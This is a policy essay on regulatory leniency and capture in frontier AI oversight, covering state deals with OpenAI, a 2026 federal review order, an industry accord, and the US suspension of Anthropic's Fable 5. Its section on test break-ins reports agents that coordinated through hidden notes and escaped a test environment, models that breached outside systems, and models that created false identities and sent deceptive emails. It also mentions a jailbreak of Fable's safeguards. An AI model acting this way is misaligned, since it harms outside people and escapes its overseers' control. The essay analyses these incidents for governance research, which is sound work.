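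The safety committee can stop releases but is not required to. Neither state set a minimum testing period or a level of danger at which the committee must act, so people inside OpenAI hold much of the discretion that a regulator might have had. The 21 days give the attorney general time to object to a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't expressly let him veto one. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) raised unanswered questions about what would keep the nonprofit independent, and OpenAI did not reply to the outlet's request for details.

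Whether the two attorneys general were lenient depends on what the result is compared with. They were strict if it is compared with OpenAI's first plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that opposed the plan, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement. But it also maintains that the restructuring conflicts with OpenAI's charitable mission, and on that view the attorneys general were lenient because they allowed something they should have stopped.

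The opening paragraphs of the Californian memorandum also mention thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to the state, and future tax revenue. The first undertaking is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. An official who settles terms with one large employer can accept weaker safety terms in exchange for jobs, although the memorandum doesn't prove that Bonta did. Concern for local employment was the best predictor of leniency among state bank examiners.

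Google and Meta have no similar obligations to either state, because they were never charities. OpenAI has these duties because its founders incorporated it as a charity, even though its models may be no more dangerous than its rivals'.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of powerful models before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had planned to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the event. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If lobbying caused the cut, the companies won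 it for all developers at once, as one would expect in an industry small enough to lobby jointly.

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence.

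Officials took two months to work out the details. In early August they presented a framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration does not plan to publish it. According to her sources, the framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national-security risk", but officials have not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside it.

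The same procedure formally applies to every developer, but undefined terms and an unpublished text let officials decide coverage company by company. If officials told Larkfield that its model was not quite state of the art, its rivals would have no published definition to cite in a complaint and might never learn of the decision. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

If the test questions were published, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers could learn what the government worries about. Officials could classify the benchmark and still publish the definitions, the time limits and the list of models under review, which would reveal much less.

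The scheme may also disadvantage companies that take part. Submitted models reportedly go into high-security environments where the developer's employees have limited access to them. A company that stayed out could keep using its new model internally for those 30 days, including to build the next one.

People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, who thinks the scheme is too burdensome, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller laboratories told Nolan they fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that took part.

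### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for these layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

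| Layer | What the companies will do | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and use, for example for hacking and for biological and chemical threats | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Internal team that checks the controls and fixes faults | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
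| Independent external auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Independent committee of the board | Meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

Like SB 53, the Accord has one text for every company but lets each company decide nearly all of the content. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. The minimum standards due in January are also internal, so a signatory with weak controls and a lenient auditor could meet every date in the table. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and establish standards together, which could narrow the differences. But competitors setting their own standards will find it easiest to agree on whatever the least careful member already does. Crowell & Moring say that such meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged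 coordination to slow the pace of AI.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company misses a date, officials won't have to decide whether to punish it, so they cannot show forbearance in the strict sense. But an accord without penalties is as lenient as possible at the sanction step when measured against an outside standard, such as ninety days of tests, and it is equally lenient to every company.

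A company's public commitment to an independent audit might be indirectly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that announced an audit but never commissioned one could be accused of deception. The commission would still have to choose to bring the case, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has another role that might make him reluctant.

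Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days to report to the president, until about the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will consult AI companies, among other groups. Ferguson is therefore in charge of investigating developers while also helping to run a body that works with them and that the president has told to keep America ahead. This brings him the kind of contact that Kwak associates with cultural capture, though it doesn't show that he will be lenient.

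The Force may recommend stricter rules. Under its charter, as reported by Hindustan Times, it is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, but the SEC let Lehman Brothers miss its cash standard and the Federal Reserve was slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress's authority.

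### When models broke into other organisations' systems

In the summer of 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents come closest to a natural test of regulatory leniency towards AI developers, because the three companies had similar failures within weeks of each other.

| Developer | What happened | When the developer disclosed it | Apparent cause |
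|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A large number of agents entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July, with more detail in early August | Agents in a security test began to coordinate with one another and got out of the test environment |
| Anthropic | A model breached outside systems | Late July | A fault in how people had set up the test environment |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems and made unauthorised changes | Early August | A contractor's mistake gave the model access to the internet |

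Nolan describes the Meta and OpenAI cases, and reports that the contractor in Meta's case, a testing company called Irregular, likened it to Anthropic's.

Authorities have so far responded mostly with investigations. Ferguson opened an FTC inquiry into unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers at several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expected the FTC to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. According to Crowell & Moring, state attorneys general, congressional committees and foreign governments were also investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively at the time. An inquiry that covers several companies at least suggests equal treatment at the start. Officials usually show leniency later, when they decide whom to charge and what settlement to accept.

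It isn't clear that any of the three developers breached a requirement that officials could have excused. The obvious candidate is the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In June, Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise enforcing it against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, a month before the break-ins at Hugging Face. But the law is aimed at people who intend the access, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving that anyone at Meta intended a break-in that began with a contractor's error. A decision not to prosecute Meta could therefore reflect an ordinary reading of the law rather than leniency.

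Safety laws are not much clearer. The Force's question about compulsory notification suggests that federal law has a gap on this point. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act do require developers to report some serious incidents, but it is doubtful whether a break-in that injured nobody would qualify under SB 53. If such a break-in did qualify, and California took no action over a late report, outsiders would probably not find out, because the state keeps the reports confidential.

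A regulator may also have good reason to be lenient with a developer that reports its own problems, since heavy penalties would discourage others from doing so. A uniform rule can build in this leniency in advance, for instance by halving the fine for any developer that reports a break-in within 72 hours. Every company would then qualify on the same terms, and officials would not have to decide who deserved leniency.

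Anthropic's and Meta's cases are the closest pair for judging whether officials treated similar cases alike, since both began with a badly configured test. OpenAI's case differs in ways that could justify a harsher response. Its agents were evaluating an unreleased model, and company researchers traced the trouble back to early May, when the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. If the FTC eventually penalised only OpenAI, it could reasonably say that the company had had longer to notice the problem.

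A sample of three companies is too small to distinguish good judgement from favouritism. If the FTC penalised only the company that the administration likes least, a random choice would have produced the same result one time in three. Investigators are not assigned to AI developers on a fixed timetable, as examiners were to banks, and the investigations have not yet produced decisions to compare.

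In July the UK government's AI Security Institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests of their cyber skills. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, but its researchers don't fully understand why the models acted against real targets.

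The British institute counts these as a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, so the gap between 17 and 2 is poor evidence that one company was more careless. A government that criticised the developers would also draw attention to its own test design, which complicates official responses. In Boot and Thakor's model, the regulator delays closing a bank for much the same reason. To its credit, the institute published the number and is building new network controls and live monitoring.

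### Firm-specific power used against a company

An official with the discretion to spare one developer can also use it to single one out for harsh treatment. The US government took two actions against Anthropic in 2026 that are relevant to this risk.

The first dispute arose from a military contract. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful military purposes, and the company refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic, ABD'nin güvenlik talimatı sonrası yeni yapay zeka modellerine erişimi askıya aldı* (Oran, 2026) gives the dates. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or risk losing its government contracts. On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 6 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 9 March,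 Anthropic filed two lawsuits accusing officials of unlawful retaliation.

A US judge has since thrown out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), but the company was still suing at the end of June.

A supply-chain designation goes further than a customer's ordinary right to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, because it can also discourage military contractors from using the supplier's products. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how people could use its models; its complaint was not that the company had neglected safety. If the same government also set safety duties separately for each developer, officials could offer an easier safety agreement to a company that gave the military what it wanted, or a harder one to a company that refused. Uniform duties that nobody may waive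 would prevent officials from trading safety terms for military cooperation, but they would not stop the government from using its contracts as leverage.

#### The suspension of Fable 5

The second action concerned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which the company released in early June, is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter barring any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model without US permission. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer.

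The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). CNN later learned that Amazon had reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that was supposed to unlock Mythos-level abilities (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

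Officials eased the control on Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 26 June and lifted both controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In a letter that Bloomberg saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deal with the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Publicly, he said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models.

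Some evidence suggests that hostility played a part. The suspension came three months after the supply-chain designation. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who wrote after the letter arrived that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". The remark was pointed, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Lutnick, not Davies, issued the order, and relations between Anthropic and parts of the government had reportedly begun to improve.

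The government's treatment of OpenAI is also evidence against revenge as the full explanation. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". Officials therefore restricted both companies' newest models within a few weeks, though they made a request of OpenAI and issued an order to its rival. The request was probably hard to refuse, because the rival's models had just gone offline.

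The government's action in June is harder to defend when compared with its response to the summer's break-ins. In June officials shut down Fable over a weakness that, by Anthropic's account, had led to no harmful result. After models had actually entered other organisations' systems, the federal responses that Baker Botts and Crowell & Moring describe were an investigation, a task force and a voluntary accord. Some of the difference may be justified, because Fable already had a vast number of customers, whereas the break-ins happened in tests that the developers could stop themselves. Export controls also suit worries about foreign users better than they suit laboratory accidents, although Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether the law allows officials to use them to restrict access to a model at all. Still, nobody has published a standard that would justify a shutdown for the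 June weakness but not for the later break-ins.

Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that the standard applied to Fable would halt nearly every new release in the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if the claim is right, firm-specific enforcement lets officials choose which developer to act against, since every developer falls short of the standard.

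The speed of the release raises the opposite suspicion, that officials let Anthropic off lightly for a serious weakness. Wells Fargo waited more than seven years for the Federal Reserve to lift its growth cap, and outside reviewers had to examine its fixes first. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, after private talks and pledges that neither side published in full. If the weakness was trivial, officials should not have imposed the ban at all. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce, a term that fits a settlement between two parties better than a safety finding.

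Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Even a modest version of that process, requiring the Commerce Department to try the same jailbreak on rival models and publish the results once it was safe to do so, would have helped outsiders judge whether Fable was unusually dangerous or Anthropic was singled out because it was unpopular.

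## What AI governance researchers argue, and how far the comparisons hold

After officials suspended Fable 5, Anthropic asked for a clear statutory process. Several researchers would give officials more freedom than such a process usually allows, because they doubt that anyone can yet write good detailed rules for frontier AI. They disagree about how much freedom officials need and how soon rules should replace it.

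### Judgement first or rules first

Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies from using more than a set amount of computation to train a model unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes or revoke a licence. The duty to submit would be uniform, but supervisors would largely decide what each company must do afterwards.

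Wills's main reason for favoring supervision is that the technology changes fast and the gravest risks are still speculative, so detailed rules written now could soon be useless. Supervisors would also learn about models that a company uses internally and hasn't announced. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would work and where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, which include capture. Wills thinks that frontier AI still meets both conditions.

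Wills also expects companies that share information to get lighter oversight. This is a sensible way to win cooperation, but it makes leniency hard to recognise. If a supervisor lets Larkfield stop testing after thirty days, she can say that Larkfield had earned her trust, and there is no written test period to judge her decision against. Wills could reply that ninety days of the wrong test would protect nobody. That is a good argument against fixing the content of tests in law, but a weaker one against simple duties to keep records, report incidents and let officials talk to staff, which go out of date much more slowly.

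Bennett would go further and assign a standing team to each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the biggest banks. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, five developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors. Bennett argues that companies learn to satisfy any report whose format they can predict, and that the worst dangers may arise while a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research. Tests timed to a product launch would miss those dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this argument some support, since a supervisor with access to OpenAI's internal repository might have noticed the agents' notes to one another well before July.

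Bennett concedes that supervision makes capture worse, because supervisors have wide discretion and promise to keep what they learn confidential. He answers other objections by pointing out that every kind of regulation has the same problems. For example, a company can hide things from a supervisor, but it can hide them more easily from an official who only reads its annual reports. He can't give that answer for capture, so he relies on safeguards that bank and nuclear regulators already use.

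He also notes that firms in supervised industries usually pay for their supervision through fees. If five developers paid equal fees, the agency would lose a fifth of its income when one dropped below the threshold. Dependence on fees was one suggested reason state bank examiners were lenient, so a legislature might do better to fund an AI supervisor from general taxation.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat wide discretion as an early stage of regulation. They propose starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers complied, while the government urgently built up its own expertise. Most specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a named test protocol, would come later.

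Schuett and his co-authors list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that anyone who disputes them might prefer more rules at the start. One is that many safety practices are still new. The summer's break-ins, two of which began with badly configured tests, suggest that this remains true. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise, but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These two assumptions are harder to reconcile, because an official who couldn't design a good test may struggle to see that Larkfield's is a bad one. Checking a plan is often easier than devising it, but the paper also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public's, so the official would be checking the work of someone with a reason to mislead her.

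The later move to rules may also never happen, because vague duties suit both developers, who can argue about what they mean, and officials, who keep their discretion. When Congress left the Federal Reserve to design its own triggers after 2008, Edwards predicted that the Fed would avoid limiting its own discretion. A legislature could set a date by which the regulator must replace each principle with a rule or explain publicly why it hasn't.

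The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants binding minimum standards from the start. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would still write its own safety framework, but it would have to meet federal standards. Government examiners would check whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general has no clear power to act against a company because its framework is inadequate.

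ARI would let the regulator revise the standards periodically but never reduce the level of safety they provide. This would stop officials from quietly loosening a rule for everyone, as the thrift regulators did. But officials who know they can't lower a standard later may set it low to begin with, much as a more credible rule can turn out more lenient in Agur's model. The regulator might also have to keep a test that turns out to be useless. To address this, ARI would let officials relax a technical requirement if advances in safety science allowed it, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. Since nobody can yet measure that margin, officials would have to judge it, which would restore some of the discretion ARI wants to remove.

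### Companies, models and approvals

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus more on what triggers a duty than on how strict it is. They would cover any company that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A threshold based on training computation can miss dangerous models. They give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill of that year.

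Definitions based on models also give a lenient official another way to help a company. If the ninety-day duty applies to each new model, Larkfield can describe its next release as an update to an old one, and the official can agree. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or releasing, and report major decisions in between. Larkfield would then gain much less by calling a new model an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against duties that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because a developer could avoid them by not looking for it.

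A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing itself into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. A regulator inclined to leniency might still ignore it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that cheap models from small companies will become dangerous too, but argue that the largest developers would still need separate oversight because they would face the newest risks first.

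The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a stricter model. A drug company must test a new drug and can't sell it until the agency has approved the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* why this works fairly well for drugs. The agency knows which molecule it is judging and can tell that a trial is taking place, and researchers have studied common harms such as liver damage for decades. A company with more drugs in development also has a strong reason to behave well, because it will need the agency's approval again.

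Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. People can modify a model after its approval or steal one that its developer never released. The worst harms may have no precedent, so nobody knows how likely they are or how to test for them. Carpenter and Ezell compare the usual adversarial tests of AI models to the stress tests of financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

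An approval requirement limits officials' leniency only to the extent that test results show whether a model is safe. If the results are inconclusive, officials decide for themselves, and their veto gives them broad discretion over one company at a time.

Approval can also weaken a regulator's position. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Some of the unfinished studies may have been slow or difficult rather than neglected, but a company has less reason to hurry once it can sell the drug. An AI regulator that let Larkfield release a model on a promise to finish its tests later could face similar delays.

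Carpenter and Ezell recognise that if governments wait for reliable tests before requiring approval for AI, a catastrophe may come first. They don't claim that approval is impossible, and they think governments can learn from lighter rules, as they did with medicines. AI regulators would have to learn much faster than US drug regulators did. US officials gained the power to remove unsafe drugs from sale in 1906 and began to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, but companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962.

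### What experts say about industry influence

These proposals all depend on how officials behave under pressure from companies. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who observe that pressure. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, and did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European organisations, one of them British.

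The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which companies can influence policymakers, and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories. Experts most often named these channels:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
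| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for people in the industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists, who then influence policymakers | 7 |

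The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, rather than to strict rules that shut out competitors. The former congressional staffer mentioned exemptions for particular companies. But most of the experts did not believe industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and his co-authors warn against concluding that it had.

These opinions don't measure leniency. The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much influence companies gained through it, and the table of examples may have prompted some answers. American developers also had few binding safety duties in early 2024 that officials could have enforced leniently. The experts spoke much less about enforcement than about the content of policy.

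Under a uniform duty, a company that influences which risks legislators worry about, or persuades them to raise a threshold, gets a weaker rule for every developer. If the experts were right that these are the main channels, uniform wording would not block most of the industry's influence.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. It counted 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The study has a similar limitation. It can't show how often officials gave way, because companies lobby hard around such events and the count depends on what the articles' writers chose to cover.

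### Safeguards against capture

Bennett quotes a list of safeguards from Wills's paper. There is little direct evidence on most of them, but several resemble arrangements that researchers have studied in other industries.

Wills would move supervisors to a different company at least every five years. A newcomer has no past approvals to defend, but if she has the same incentives as her predecessor, she may well be just as lenient. Rotation didn't make state bank examiners stricter, but the evidence is indirect because the rotation was between agencies rather than individuals. Rotation also wastes knowledge. A supervisor who needs a year to understand Larkfield's systems and leaves after five spends a fifth of her posting learning. An agency could keep most of the knowledge by replacing a fifth of the team each year, although the remaining members might also pass on their loyalties to the newcomers.

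A cooling-off period prevents supervisors from joining a company they have supervised until several years after they leave government, which makes a future job there less valuable as a reward for leniency. Such jobs may not have been an important reward in banking, since the study of alternating examiners found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. The pay gap that worries Wills could make them more important in AI. But the same gap makes it harder for the government to recruit under a ban, because an engineer may refuse a job that would keep her out of the industry for years. Rotating supervisors between companies adds to this problem, because with only five leading developers, a supervisor could soon be barred from most of them.

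Supervisors can also examine one issue at every company, rather than many issues at one. One team could ask all five developers for records of the same biological test. If four had tested for about ninety days and Larkfield for thirty, any leniency toward Larkfield would be hard to miss. According to Bennett, bank regulators turned to these examinations after 2008 mainly because they had neglected risks that arise between banks, so their wider use is weak evidence about capture. Better evidence comes from the European Central Bank, whose common scale for scoring banks helped auditors detect its leniency toward the riskiest ones. This safeguard works best with uniform duties, because officials can't easily compare companies that have promised different things.

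Overlapping agencies make regulatory capture harder if each can block a concession, as the FDIC can when another regulator wants to give a failing bank more time. Overlap helps less if the agencies take turns, and it can do harm if a company can choose the most lenient one.

ARI would eventually have two examiners assess each developer in every area of risk, with a review if their findings differed markedly. Private examiners would receive developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, much as auditors did in the Gujarat experiment, and could earn only a limited share of their revenue from any one developer. But government examiners would work alone until there were enough competent private ones, and ARI accepts that there may never be enough. Developers would therefore have no second assessment at the start, when the government's examiners had the least experience.

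In a peer review, officials from elsewhere re-examine some of a supervisor's decisions. A supervisor who expects this has a reason to record why she accepted a doubtful test. The successful audit reforms in Gujarat included repeat measurements by independent staff. In a 2019 report that Bennett cites, GAO concluded that the Comptroller's office could better address the risk of capture in its supervision of large banks. GAO had already criticised regulators in 1991 for treating weak banks gently. Outsiders can evidently find faults in supervision, but their criticism does not ensure that an agency corrects them.

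Officials could also be required to publish their reasons for every waiver. Rivals and legislators could then compare cases, and an official who had excused Larkfield would have to explain why she refused another developer. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical. One example is Morrison and White's result that publishing audits removes the benefit of forbearance.

The larger weakness is that an official can be lenient when judging the facts without granting a waiver, so she has no waiver to explain. A law could reduce this problem by requiring officials to publish, for every release, how long the developer tested and why the officials accepted the results, with dangerous details removed.

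### How AI differs from banks and factories

Most of the measured evidence on leniency comes from banks and factories. These differ from AI developers in ways that may affect both how lenient officials are under any rules and how much uniform duties limit officials' leniency.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all of these features. This is a reason to expect more leniency than in an ordinary industry, but nobody has measured how much more.

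#### Number of firms

Thousands of banks operate in the United States, but there are only about five leading AI developers, so inspecting each one closely is affordable. Carpenter and Ezell report that government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, whereas about a hundred people could staff Bennett's teams. An AI regulator would therefore have less excuse than a bank regulator for missing a breach.

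On the other hand, officials could not easily do without any of the five companies, which probably makes leniency more likely than it was toward the small banks in most of the studies. The small number of companies also has mixed effects on the case for uniform duties. Five companies can lobby together for a weaker general rule far more easily than thousands can, but they also watch one another closely and would quickly notice special treatment.

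#### An agreed measure of safety

Bennett points out that AI has no measure comparable to banks' capital ratios or factories' smoke emissions, and infers that regulators need more flexibility. The lack of a measure also makes leniency easier to hide, because an official can defend almost any judgement about whether a model is safe.

Prompt corrective action relied on precise thresholds, so a uniform AI duty would probably achieve less than its record suggests. Such a duty can specify how long a developer must test or how soon it must report an incident, but it cannot yet set a precise standard for the quality of the tests.

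#### Speed of change

Examiners visit a healthy bank every 12 or 18 months. An AI developer may release several models in that time, and a test that was useful for one may be nearly worthless for the next. Officials would therefore often have good reasons to depart from a detailed rule, which would make bad reasons easier to disguise. This is an argument for keeping some duties simple enough to last and revising the rest regularly. ARI's proposal includes quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research, and reports of important changes within four business days.

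Because AI development moves quickly, a short delay in enforcement can also do more harm than it would in banking. A bank regulator who does nothing for two months may only slightly increase the eventual loss, but if an AI regulator does nothing for the sixty days that Larkfield should have spent testing, Larkfield gets everything it wanted. Studies of banks, where forbearance often lasted for a year or more, may therefore understate how serious short delays would be in AI. A uniform deadline helps only if officials can act on a breach within days.

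#### The government's own stake

Governments want banks to lend and factories to employ people, so the officials who regulate them also have reasons to be lenient. But a government that insures deposits eventually pays for some of its leniency toward banks, which gives at least one agency, the insurer, a financial reason to be strict. No public fund covers the harm a dangerous AI model might do, so no agency has the same reason to act early.

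Governments also gain more directly from AI developers' success. They buy the models for military and civilian work, and they worry about losing a technological lead to rival countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how large America's lead is and which kinds of regulation would protect or erode it. An official who believes the lead is small can excuse a developer's missed test on national security grounds, which outsiders can't easily dispute.

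*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, predicts that many groups besides the AI industry would try to influence one. AI could threaten the incomes of schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and some of them would want stricter limits. But they would not necessarily want better tests for biological or cyber risks, so their influence might make a regulator stricter about the wrong things.

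On balance, the government's stake makes leniency toward the whole domestic industry more likely than the evidence from banks suggests. Uniform duties would do little to prevent that, but they are more useful for stopping officials from offering one company easier safety terms in exchange for its cooperation. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates this danger.
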